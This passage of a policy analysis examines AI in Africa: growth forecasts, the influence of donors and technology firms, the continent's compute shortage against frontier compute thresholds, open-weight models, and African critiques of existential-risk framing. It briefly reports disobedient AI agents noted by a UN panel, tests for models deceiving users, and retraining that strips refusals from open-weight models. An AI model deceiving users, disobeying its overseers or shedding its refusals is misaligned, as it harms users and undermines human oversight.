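The AU's other estimate, $110–220 billion a year from generative AI, is at least possible, at 3% to 6% of GDP. It assumes that Africa gets 5% of McKinsey's worldwide estimate, whose lower end the AU seems to have miscopied as $2.2 trillion instead of $2.6 trillion. McKinsey's *Leading, not lagging* has since estimated $61–103 billion for Africa, about half the AU's figure. That is 2.3% of McKinsey's world total, close to the GSMA's figure for Africa's share of the AI market. McKinsey adds that older kinds of AI would more than double the sum, so the AU's range is not far off as an estimate for all AI.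 But McKinsey finds more than half of the value from generative AI in seven sectors, which include banking, retail, telecommunications and mining but not farming, the AU's first priority.

Other forecasts differ even more. eTrade for all's *Africa's AI Revolution* describes a study by the consulting firm Bazara Tech for the African Development Bank that projected up to $1 trillion of extra GDP by 2035. Akintaro (2024) reported a study linked to Google and the consultancy Public First that forecast just over $30 billion in ten years.

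| Estimate | Gain from AI | Compared with GDP |
|---|---|---|
| GSMA, in UKTIN | $2.9 trillion by 2030 | 85% |
| African Union, citing PwC | $1.5 trillion | 44% |
| Bazara Tech, in eTrade for all | up to $1 trillion by 2035 | 29% |
| African Union, using McKinsey's world total | $110–220 billion a year | 3–6% |
| McKinsey, generative AI only | $61–103 billion a year | 2–3% |
| Schindler and colleagues, high adoption, sub-Saharan Africa | – | about 4% after ten years |
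| Google-linked study, in Akintaro | just over $30 billion in ten years | 1% |
| IMF, current conditions, sub-Saharan Africa | – | 0.2% after ten years |

The percentages for the dollar estimates use the AU's figure of $3.4 trillion. The forecasters do not all measure the same thing, but the largest forecast is hundreds of times the smallest.

Schindler and colleagues offer the best current evidence, because they estimate how exposed different jobs are to AI in each country and then vary how fast AI spreads. If adoption is fast and wide, GDP in sub-Saharan Africa could be about 4% higher after a decade, or almost half a percentage point of extra growth a year. The main obstacles are a lack of electricity, internet access and skills. Without improvements in these, the gain is 0.2%, which an IMF opinion piece, Global Issues' *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI—If It Moves Now* (2026), calls "little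 more than a rounding error". The economic case for AI in Africa therefore depends largely on investment in power lines and schools, and the evidence supports governments building those first.

AI may also widen the gap with rich countries. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, estimate that AI could raise growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income ones, and that better preparation would probably not make up the whole difference. Both IMF studies model a technology that is changing quickly. Much more capable AI could increase the gains or take away jobs that African countries are counting on.

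### Donors and technology companies

Companies that sell AI have helped spread the large estimates. Leadership, a Nigerian newspaper, reported that Microsoft's government affairs director for Africa had applied PwC's $1.2 trillion and 5.6% to Africa alone. In October 2024, Google's director for West Africa promoted the $1.5 trillion figure, according to Ecofin Agency's *AI Could Add $1.5 Trillion to Africa's GDP by 2030* (2024). The Google-linked study, published a month earlier, had given a figure fifty times smaller. The African Union repeated its own version in a press release, *Africa at the Forefront of AI Revolution* (2025).

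Companies influence governments in other ways too. Google had invested more than $900 million in Africa by May 2024, as Akintaro reported. Kagame co-chairs a global commission on AI with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Its members include the heads of Nvidia and Amazon and senior executives of Microsoft and Google, and its stated aims are trust in AI, wider access and shared benefits. These firms gain when Africans adopt AI, so they have a strong reason to encourage policy that begins with adoption.

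UNESCO, the United Nations' organisation for education, science and culture, was more closely involved in the drafting. The African Union (AU) thanks it for technical support and lists several of its staff among the contributors. The AU recommends UNESCO's test of a country's readiness for AI, its method for assessing AI's ethical impact and its courses in media literacy. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI covers issues such as privacy, non-discrimination and transparency. This may help explain why, when the AU does discuss risk, it treats it mostly as a question of ethics and rights.

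Donors also frame their AI work as development. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the Swedish aid agency fund the Artificial Intelligence for Development programme, and since 2022 they have also supported an African Observatory on Responsible AI. The German aid agency runs FAIR Forward, which offers training and advice. Foreign partners still help write national strategies. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* that they reviewed Gabon's draft with government officials in November.

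Outsiders probably strengthened African governments' existing preference for development, and gave them much of the vocabulary for it, rather than choosing it for them. In 2019, before UNESCO's Recommendation or the Observatory existed, African ministers asked for a think tank to recommend AI projects in line with Agenda 2063, which is older still. At least one of these donors is also willing to fund safety work, since Canada helps to pay for the AI safety laboratory in Cape Town.

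### Can safety wait until countries are richer?

Several of these arguments treat safety as a luxury good, something people spend a larger share of their income on as they get richer. Critics can reply that dependence on foreign companies builds up now, while countries are poor. Suppose a ministry puts its tax records on one foreign company's cloud, trains its staff on that company's AI and stops maintaining its own software. After ten years it may be unable to switch providers, even if the AI turns out to be unsafe or the company doubles its prices. Poor countries also have less to fall back on when a system fails.

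The objection is right about contracts. Before signing, a government can demand, at little cost, the right to move its data elsewhere, prompt notice of accidents and a way to keep working when the AI is switched off. These terms may be impossible to get afterwards. The African Union has proposed rules for buying AI, and public registers of the systems that governments use and the incidents they cause. Neither requires a laboratory or a large budget, so opportunity cost is a weak reason to delay them.

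However, Schindler and colleagues warn that waiting to adopt AI could also lock countries into a productivity gap that would be hard to reverse, since power and internet networks take years to build. A finance minister who hears both warnings can reasonably keep building and buying, with more care about the terms. But better contracts would not stop someone abroad from using a frontier model to make a biological weapon. A single small state can do very little about that kind of danger, and its best chance of doing more is to act with its neighbours.

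## Does a shortage of computing power make frontier AI rules irrelevant to Africa?

Africa's shortage of computing power is a much weaker reason to leave frontier AI alone than it seems. The argument is simpler than those about budgets or votes. Rules on frontier AI apply mainly to the companies that train it, and it is nearly true that Africa lacks the computing power to do so.

### How much compute Africa has

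Africa has about 18% of the world's people but, by every estimate here, 1% or less of the world's data-centre capacity, which operators measure by the electricity the computers can draw. The Africa Data Centres Association put the continent's active capacity in 2026 at 360 megawatts (MW), or 0.6% of the world's, as ITWeb reported. The research firm Xalam Analytics puts it at 500 to 600 MW, according to Okonji (2026), in *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute*. An official of the World Bank's private-sector arm called 500 MW 1% of the global total, but The Guardian Nigeria's *Africa’s digital capacity lags as 1.4b people shares 1% compute power* puts that total at 122,000 MW, which would make the share 0.4%.

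Africa's share of AI compute is smaller still, at about 0.2% of the world total, according to a Xalam estimate cited in The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global ‘compute’ gap*. New construction is unlikely to change the proportions much. TechAfrica News (2026) reports a forecast that African data-centre capacity will triple to about 1,200 MW by 2030 while global capacity quadruples, which would reduce Africa's share of the total by a quarter.

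The chips in Africa cost more to use. In May 2026, an hour on an H100, an Nvidia chip widely used to train AI, cost about $13.55 in Africa, compared with a global average of $7.32. These figures come from a single price-tracking company, whose chief executive blames limited supply and expensive energy, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026).

Most African developers have no such chip. A study of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform for machine-learning competitions, cited in a Brookings essay, found that only 1% had graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models) on their premises, and 4% paid to use them over the internet. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or free online tools with tight limits. Donations help a little. At a forum in Nairobi in February 2026, the Italian computing centre Cineca, Amazon's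 cloud business and Microsoft promised 1.5 million GPU hours to 130 African innovators, according to the Italian Embassy in Nairobi's *Datapoints and Web stats Nairobi AI Forum* (2026). Split evenly, that is about sixteen chips each for a month, which is generous for someone building a crop-disease app, but the whole donation equals only a thousand chips for two months.

### What has been built

The most advanced of the new projects is in Cape Town. Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, planned to have its first cluster of Nvidia chips running by June 2025 and then to build in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, according to NTU's *Nvidia and Zimbabwean billionaire to boost African AI capacity* (2025). The Cape Town site went live in May 2026, almost a year late. Masiyiwa had spoken of 12,000 GPUs across the five sites, including 3,000 in Cape Town, according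 to ITWeb Brainstorm. In Tredger's *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions* (2026), a Cassava executive now puts the Cape Town number at 2,000. That was still enough to rank 36th in June on TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, though many of the largest AI clusters never appear on it.

The site is already full, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Popa's *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (2026). Cassava is therefore seeking up to $1 billion, mostly to buy more chips, though the talks may not lead to a deal. In Egypt, it is working with Vodafone on what they call the country's first sovereign AI data centre. *400 NVIDIA GPUs to power a South African AI cloud* (tech.africa, 2026) reports that four other companies began installing just over 400 GPUs in South Africa in August and described the result as Africa's most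 powerful AI cloud. Cassava, however, had about five times as many chips in Cape Town. The most ambitious plan is for a 500 MW site near Casablanca, which Nvidia confirmed in September (Whitehead, 2026, *NVIDIA Confirms Morocco in Two African AI Compute Projects*). Its capacity alone would exceed the association's figure for the whole continent today.

Kenya's experience is a reason to be careful with such plans. In May 2024, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 promised a $1 billion geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria, in the Rift Valley. Two years later they had not started construction. President William Ruto blamed the electricity supply, telling an audience that Kenya would have to shut off power to half the country to switch on the data centre. But the first phase needed only 100 MW, about 3% of Kenya's capacity of about 3,000 MW, though the developers meant to grow to 1,000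 MW.

Money seems to have mattered at least as much. An official at Kenya's investment agency told the Rwandan newspaper The New Times, in an article carried by allAfrica, that G42 wanted state guarantees for the full expansion, which would have left taxpayers with the risk. Kenya's Treasury never approved the project, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026). Reports differ on whether the project is over. The New Times wrote that it did not proceed, while TechCabal's *AI is now a geopolitical asset* reports that it is on hold and talks are continuing. In September, Whitehead's *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (2026) still called it Microsoft's most stalled African project.

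The Africa Forward Summit, which France and Kenya hosted in Nairobi in May 2026, produced large pledges but little specific to compute. President Emmanuel Macron announced €23 billion of investment, of which €9 billion is to come from African partners. African Business' *France unveils $27bn of commitments at Africa Forward Summit* (2026) lists AI among the investment's purposes, along with energy, farming, health care and culture, but gives no separate sum for it. The French development agency (AFD) promised to pay for the first phase of a network of research supercomputers, but AFD's *Africa Forward* gives no amount. Thirty heads of state signed a declaration committing them to raise public and private money for data centres and compute.

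### The irrelevance argument

The case for ignoring frontier rules can be set out in four steps.

1. Frontier AI laws apply to developers who use more than a certain amount of compute to train a model.
2. No African developer is near that amount.
3. An African law of the same kind would therefore bind nobody at home.
4. Rules on frontier AI are therefore irrelevant to Africa.

The first step is mostly right. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Some US laws, including one California passed in 2025, set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Legislators chose training compute because developers can estimate it before they finish a model, and models trained with more of it have usually been more capable. The EU can also designate a model below its threshold as posing systemic risk,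 and it places lighter duties on smaller general-purpose models.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they average 40% of that speed, a thousand H100s would perform about 3.5 × 10²² operations a day and take nearly eight years to reach 10²⁶. Renting them for that long at the African price would cost about $940 million.

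The table repeats the calculation for larger clusters. Cape Town's cluster has 1,984 H200 chips, judging by its core count on TOP500. H200s have more memory than H100s but calculate at the same speed. The last column is explained below.

| Chips | To 10²⁵ (EU) | To 10²⁶ (some US laws) | To 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9½ months | 7.9 years | 80 days |
| 1,984 (Cassava, Cape Town) | 5 months | 4 years | 41 days |
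| 12,000 (Cassava's plan for five sites) | 24 days | 8 months | 7 days |
| 40,000 | 7 days | 72 days | 2 days |

The hardware is closer to the European threshold than the argument implies. A customer with sole use of Cassava's Cape Town site for five months could train a model above 10²⁵ floating-point operations. DeepSeek's V3 model is a precedent for training on this scale. Its technical report, from December 2024, gives about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training, on chips similar to the H100, which Cape Town could supply in two months.

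Nobody is likely to do this soon. Reaching 10²⁵ would cost about $94 million at the African price, and no African developer is known to have spent anything close to that on one model. The third row is also optimistic, because the 12,000 chips would be spread across five countries and training needs very fast connections between chips. Tredger quotes Cassava's estimate that 40,000 GPUs would need more than 100 MW, which is over a quarter of the association's figure for all of Africa's data centres. The second step of the argument is therefore correct today, as much because developers lack money as because they lack chips.

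### A threshold that stays still

This may not remain correct, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train now would need 36 times fewer in two years, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴. A thousand H100s could perform that many in 80 days for about $26 million.

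This projection assumes that the sixfold rate continues, that African developers learn the new methods, many of which the leading companies keep secret, and that the chips run day and night without serious failures. It counts only the final training run, leaving out data, salaries and the earlier experiments, which also use a great deal of compute. Eighty days is therefore closer to a lower limit than a forecast. The frontier would also have advanced by then, so the African model would match the leading models of two years earlier.

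A model trained with 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations could still be dangerous, even though it would fall below both the European and Californian thresholds. If a model can help a novice make a pathogen in 2026, an equally capable model can do so in 2028, when it is no longer considered frontier. If an African government had copied either threshold into its own law, that law might not presume any special risk from the country's first developer worth regulating.

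Compute thresholds already miss some frontier models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the company's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He did not say whether they exceeded the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. His figures suggest that a fixed compute threshold is a poor measure of danger. They do not mean that Africa can now build frontier models, since he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

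### From no developers to no relevance

The third step still holds, at least for now, because a Kenyan copy of California's law would bind nobody in Kenya. The fourth step does not follow, because people can use a model and be harmed by it even if nobody in their country could have trained it.

African countries import most of their medicines, but their regulators still decide which ones pharmacies may sell. They often rely on assessments by the World Health Organization or by regulators in richer countries instead of repeating every trial. AI models reach Africa in much the same way. When a bank in Lagos connects its customer service to an American model, its customers depend on whatever testing the developer did in California. Rules made in California and Brussels already affect the models Africans get, and an importing country can use a threshold too. For example, a government could require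 any company selling it a model covered by the EU's rules to hand over the safety documents it prepared under those rules. The government could do this without chips of its own, though it would need officials who can understand the documents.

Law can also place duties on organisations that never train a model. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system, such as a hospital that sorts patients with one. A government might require deployers to keep a human in charge of decisions and report serious accidents. An importer, such as a local firm that resells a foreign system, might have to check that the maker tested it and name a contact for the regulator. The EU's AI Act places such duties on both deployers and importers of systems it classes as high-risk. Public buyers have the most direct power. Besides setting the contract terms described earlier, a ministry can insist on seeing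 the test results and being told when the supplier replaces the model with a new version.

These are largely ordinary product rules, as a defender of the irrelevance argument could point out. The hospital needs a human in charge whether its software is at the frontier or ten years old. This is a good reason for African legislators to write rules about uses first. But an agent that can operate a bank's computers for hours without supervision creates dangers that older software did not, so a rule on deployers has to take account of what the model can do. These duties also reach only organisations that a regulator can find and fine, which leaves out criminal gangs and anyone attacking from abroad.

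### Open-weight models in Africa

Imported AI is hardest to regulate when the model can be downloaded, because a developer that has published a model's weights can't monitor their use or withdraw them. Running a model also needs far less hardware than training one. DeepSeek-R1, a large open-weight model from January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, which need about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Eight of the chips in Cape Town have 1,128 gigabytes of memory between them, enough to hold the model. Cassava has begun to offer Nvidia's Nemotron models from its own machines, according to Cassava Technologies' *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption* (October 2026). An African company can therefore supply advanced AI to its neighbours without having trained any.

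Open-weight models have a strong case on grounds of access. A health ministry can run one on servers in its own capital, so patients' records never leave the country. Local engineers can adapt it with the Hausa or Dholuo recordings described earlier, and a foreign company cannot raise the price or switch it off. Open models can also run cheaply. According to Brookings, DeepSeek-R1 cost about 3% as much to run as comparable closed models at the time. The leaders in Nairobi called for open-weight AI for similar reasons, as part of what People Daily's *Forward Summit declaration* (2026) describes as a "third path" away from dependence on a few technological powers.

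Even with open-weight models, African countries still depend on Nvidia for chips and on foreign developers to decide whether to publish the next model. Brookings notes that OpenAI and the French company Mistral both became less open as they grew, and that a US rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models to Africa. A ministry can keep using the open-weight model it has, which is valuable, but it has no right to a better one.

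Open weights also help people who study safety. Sienka Dounia, an African researcher on AI alignment, told Brookings that developers are often sceptical when he asks for access to their models. He needs no permission to study a model he can download. He can examine its internals as well as its answers, retrain it to behave more safely, and repeat a test on the same version a year later. African researchers could test such models in languages and situations that foreign developers neglect. But the shortage of compute limits this work too, because a laptop cannot run the large models whose safety matters most.

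The same freedom also helps people who want to do harm. Retraining can remove a model's refusals as well as strengthen them, and it takes a tiny fraction of the original compute. A company that sells access over the internet can spot a user asking about nerve agents and close the account, but nobody monitors a downloaded copy. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones, so a dangerous ability that appears at the frontier may soon be available to anyone with a few servers.

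An African ban on downloading open-weight models would do little to prevent their misuse. People elsewhere could still get the weights and use them against African targets, while researchers and start-ups in the country with the ban would lose their cheapest tools. African governments are therefore probably right to favour access to models that are already public. Unreleased models are a harder case. In Nairobi, the leaders asked for both open-weight systems and safe, secure AI, but a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen cannot be safely released with open weights. Governments that want open weights therefore have a reason to ask developers to test models thoroughly before release, since nobody can recall them afterwards.

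## Why do many scholars of AI ethics in Africa put present harms before existential risk?

African governments put development first largely because of money, staffing and votes. Many scholars of AI ethics in Africa also rank existential risk low, but for moral and political reasons, and they distrust some of the development projects too. They think that companies and governments already use AI in ways that hurt Africans, and that talk of human extinction draws attention away from the victims.

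The argument usually combines four claims: that existential risk is improbable, or at least impossible to test; that attention to it distracts from present harms; that the warnings benefit the companies that build AI; and that they present as new a kind of catastrophe that colonised peoples have already lived through. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a company might well profit from a warning that is also correct. Nobody seems to have polled African scholars on these claims, and several of the best-known critics work in Europe or the United States.

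### Colonial patterns

In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the Ethiopian cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane compares Western technology companies to colonial powers. She argues that they hold power without armies, by owning the infrastructure through which people talk, borrow and do business. In 2016, for example, Facebook announced that it was mapping the population of most of Africa from satellite images. Birhane objects that the company gave itself the authority to do this and presented it as humanitarian aid. Imported systems also leave less room for local ones, and she cites an estimate that Nigeria imports 90% of its software.

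She objects to a business model, not to AI as such, and she praises a Kenyan researcher's AI model for spotting disease in cassava plants. She gives a reason to care about present harms but does not discuss existential risk, so she offers no view on how the two compare.

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, come closer to comparing present harms with existential risk. Two of them worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They look for "coloniality", meaning patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, in biased automated decisions, badly paid data work and rules that concentrate power in a few hands. They criticise the Asilomar principles, a set of guidelines from 2017, for concentrating on autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They call both issues critical, but object that the guidelines leave out whose values count and who bears the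 risks, even though people in conflict zones in developing countries face the dangers first.

In *The New Empire of AI* (2024), Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Center on AI Governance, calls growing inequality the biggest threat to what AI could achieve. She also connects talk of existential threats with the struggle for power between the United States and China, according to the University of Cape Town's *The Global Empire of AI* (2025). She was one of the lead drafters of the African Union's Continental Strategy (World Economic Forum, *Rachel Adams*), so the critique has had at least one direct route into African policy, though she may not have written the strategy's chapter on risk.

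### The evidence on present harms

The harm to data workers is the best documented. In January 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had relied on workers in Nairobi to label passages describing child abuse, murder and torture, so that its software could learn to filter out such text. Their employer, the outsourcing firm Sama, paid them between $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax. Under its contracts, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama said this also covered its other costs and that workers could take home up to $3.74. The pay for this unusual work was ordinary by local standards, since the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then about $1.52 an hour.

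Sama also employed people to remove violent and sexual posts from Facebook. In 2024 Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, assessed 144 of the 185 former moderators who were suing Facebook's owner, Meta, and found severe post-traumatic stress disorder in 81% of them. The claimants who volunteered for assessment were not a random sample, and there was no comparison group, so the rate among all moderators may be lower.

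The lawsuits have moved slowly. Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, sued Meta and Sama in 2022, alleging exploitation and union-busting. The larger group sued in 2023 over their dismissal. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it. Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024 and allowed the cases to go ahead, but at the end of that year the moderators were still waiting for a trial.

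Mohamed and colleagues call such work "complicated" because it also brings income and flexibility to places that need both. The journalist Karen Hao interviewed workers in Kenya and three South American countries for a book that, according to the Australian Book Review, moves between OpenAI's inner circle and the people who do its dirtiest work. Better pay, shorter exposure and proper counselling would remove much of the harm while keeping the jobs, although AI may soon eliminate those jobs.

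For electoral manipulation, the usual example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. Mohamed and colleagues write that it tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain, and that it meant to use them later in American and British votes. That order fits Nigeria but not Kenya, which voted in August 2017, after both the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's first victory. The Guardian reported in 2018 that the firm worked against Muhammadu Buhari in Nigeria, with a campaign that included a graphically violent video meant to frighten voters away from him. Buhari won, and the attempt at manipulation is much better documented than any effect on the result. The video was made without AI, which would make it far cheaper to produce today.

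Birhane's example of surveillance is Vumacam, a company that runs a network of cameras in Johannesburg. Its software flags "unusual behaviour". Citing reporting by the researcher Michael Kwet, Birhane writes that the people it flags are mostly Black and often manual workers such as builders. Kwet compares the system to the passbooks the apartheid state used to control where Black South Africans could go. Vumacam says its technology is neutral. Birhane gives no error rates, so it is hard to tell how much of the pattern comes from the software and how much from where the cameras are and who walks past them, but a builder stopped by security guards on his way to work suffers the same indignity whatever the cause.

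### Improbable or untestable

*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) begins with a Buddhist tale about a hare that hears a fruit fall, decides the earth is ending and starts a stampede. Caesar Atuire, a philosopher at the University of Ghana, and his co-authors point out that forecasts of extinction by AI have no statistics behind them, unlike forecasts of asteroid strikes. They quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, who agrees that the data are missing but disagrees with them about how to act without such data.

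A lack of data about an event does not make it improbable. In 2023, an editorial in the journal Nature asked people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, defends an old rule of risk management: the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Taken to extremes, the rule would justify almost any precaution against an imaginary disaster if it were terrible enough, but few experts treat the danger from AI as imaginary. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of outcomes such as extinction from human-level AI at 5%. That figure reflects opinion and may be far too high or too low.

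Jecker and colleagues also think it inconsistent to halt AI over existential risk while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant infections. The criticism is fair, but a government could resolve the inconsistency by doing more about those other threats. Drug-resistant infections are a good candidate for more action either way, since they already kill more than a million people a year and the death rate is highest in western sub-Saharan Africa.

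Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist born in Ethiopia, and the philosopher Émile Torres make a different argument, about testing. In an abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, they write that engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific purpose, but nobody can properly test an undefined one such as AGI for safety. A machine that is supposed to do everything has no specification comparable to a bridge's maximum load. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, reports their conclusion that developers should build systems with a clear and limited task. This is a reason to stop building AGI, which is more than most people who worry about extinction ask for. It does not support the claim that the danger is imaginary.

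The events of 2026 have weakened this first claim more than the others. In 2020 Birhane wrote that what people call AI is often "mere mathematical snake oil". That still describes many products, but not models that solve research-level mathematics and work for hours without supervision. Researchers can now test for some of the dangers, such as whether a model deceives its users, and the disobedient agents that the UN panel noted are real. But it is still impossible to measure the probability of extinction, as it was when Jecker and colleagues wrote.

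### Does it crowd out present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi tested the second claim in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various dangers.

Headlines about AI causing extinction made people somewhat more likely to think it could. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which people rated as more likely than extinction whatever they had read. The strongest support for the critics comes from the second experiment, where readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. This effect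 disappeared in the third, larger experiment. The results fit reasonably well with the title of one reply to the critics, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

Existential warnings also aren't very good at getting attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them and existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. An African campaigner who wants public support for AI rules would probably win more of it by talking about jobs, even if she is more worried about pathogens.

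But Hoes and Gilardi's study used only five headlines, so it cannot measure the effect of years of coverage, and it had no African participants. The claim is also more plausible for institutions than for individuals, because a summit has limited time. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in 2023, three of the four discussions of risk were about frontier dangers, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness together. When the British government renamed its AI safety institute in 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Political preferences may explain that decision just as well as fear of extinction does. Funding does not show the same pattern. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute, which studies present harms, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, just after months of news coverage of extinction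 risk.

Concern about existential risk can hardly have crowded out attention to present harms at the African Union, whose AI strategy gave existential risk one line. If governments on the continent neglect data workers or let police buy face recognition without rules, the more likely causes are enthusiasm for investment and the wish for surveillance.

### Whom the warnings serve

Jecker and colleagues see a conflict of interest when people who profit from AI lead the public debate about its ethics. A chief executive who says his product might destroy the world is also saying that it is extremely powerful, which can impress investors and persuade legislators that only experts like him can regulate it. In a shorter piece, *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), they recommend starting instead with the concentration of power in a few technology companies.

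Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build AGI to a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL, as described in *The TESCREAL Bundle* from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded. The group includes transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings, and longtermism, which makes the far future a moral priority. They trace the whole group to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that its followers use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative, since it covers a loose collection of beliefs. Even if the history is right, it explains why some people adopted an idea without showing whether the idea is true.

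The third claim does not always match how companies behave. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a California bill to make developers liable for catastrophes caused by their largest models. A company can also benefit from putting present harms first. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, warned that speculative predictions about AI should not crowd out "proximate challenges". At the time, Meta was trying to keep its former moderators' claims out of the Kenyan courts. Many of the people now warning of catastrophic risks, including most of the UN panel, also have no AI model to sell.

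As of 2026, the claim still holds as advice about whom to trust. African officials should discount what a developer says about its own models, whether it calls them dangerous or safe, and ask for independently checked evidence.

### A catastrophe that has already happened

The usual definition of existential risk, which Jecker and colleagues take from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, does not include the destruction of a single people. German forces in what is now Namibia killed, by common estimates, up to 80% of the Herero and half of the Nama between 1904 and 1908. The definition excludes these killings, though Herero survivors would have seen them as the end of their world.

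Decolonial writers add that the process never fully stopped. Mohamed and colleagues ask why Cambridge Analytica became an international scandal only once Western democracies were affected. In *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Gwagwa and Mollema (2024) argue that cultures differ on what counts as the "worst case" in AI. They fear that people in countries with no say over AI will have to accept foreign rules and ways of thinking, as colonised peoples did, and will gradually lose the concepts they use to understand their own lives.

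This is a good criticism of how people talk about existential risk, and the advances of 2026 don't weaken it, but it fails as a reason to worry less about advanced AI. Colonisation is one of the clearest examples of what happens when a group meets others with much better technology and different aims. People who study loss of control fear something similar, with machines in the stronger position. Some harms also depend very little on culture. An engineered virus would kill people in Windhoek and Washington whatever they thought intelligence was, and Windhoek would have fewer hospital beds for treating the sick.

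### Ubuntu and people not yet born

Ubuntu is a southern African ethical tradition that many people sum up as "a person is a person through other persons." On this view, people become fully human through their relationships, so morality starts from the community. Birhane draws on the same idea when she objects to companies that treat people as raw material to be "mined" for data.

Jecker and colleagues use ubuntu to argue against longtermism. Longtermists reason that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so even a small reduction in the chance of extinction could outweigh a great deal of help for the poor today. This argument requires adding up everyone's welfare impartially. Jecker and colleagues read ubuntu as a "family first" ethic, which lets people favour those close to them and makes it wrong to sacrifice one member of the group for the benefit of many.

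Some of the work these scholars cite also supports concern about existential risk. They cite the philosopher Kevin Behrens, who finds in African thought a sense of community that spans past, present and future generations. People with obligations to their ancestors and great-grandchildren have a strong reason to prevent extinction, even without counting the trillions of people who might live in the future. Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity*, likewise call for a "multigenerational" bioethics.

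The dispute over longtermism matters less for policy than it seems. If AI contributes to a catastrophe in the next ten or twenty years, most of the dead will be people alive today, many of them African children. A "family first" ethic therefore gives their parents strong reason to want to prevent it. Longtermism mainly affects how much more weight extinction deserves than a disaster that kills, say, a tenth of humanity.

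### Model risks and deployment risks

Liz Orembo makes the most practical version of this critique in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026). She works at the think tank Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy. She separates model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which arise when particular institutions use it on particular people. Model risks include deception and help with biological weapons. Deployment risks include a credit-scoring system that shuts informal traders out of loans and automated welfare with no way to appeal.

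A model can therefore pass every frontier test and still do harm. Orembo explains that safety rules tend to assume working courts, a data protection authority with real powers and a press that can expose failures. A developer's published safety report protects people only in countries where somebody can sue over it.

The line between the two kinds of risk is not always clear. Jecker and colleagues mention a standard formula in which risk is hazard multiplied by exposure and vulnerability. If a model can break into a bank's computers, that ability is the hazard, but the damage also depends on how many banks are online and how poorly they defend themselves. So by this formula, weak institutions make frontier dangers worse for Africans too. Orembo's distinction is most useful for deciding who should test what, because developers and foreign institutes can measure much of the hazard but are badly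 placed to measure vulnerability in Kisumu.

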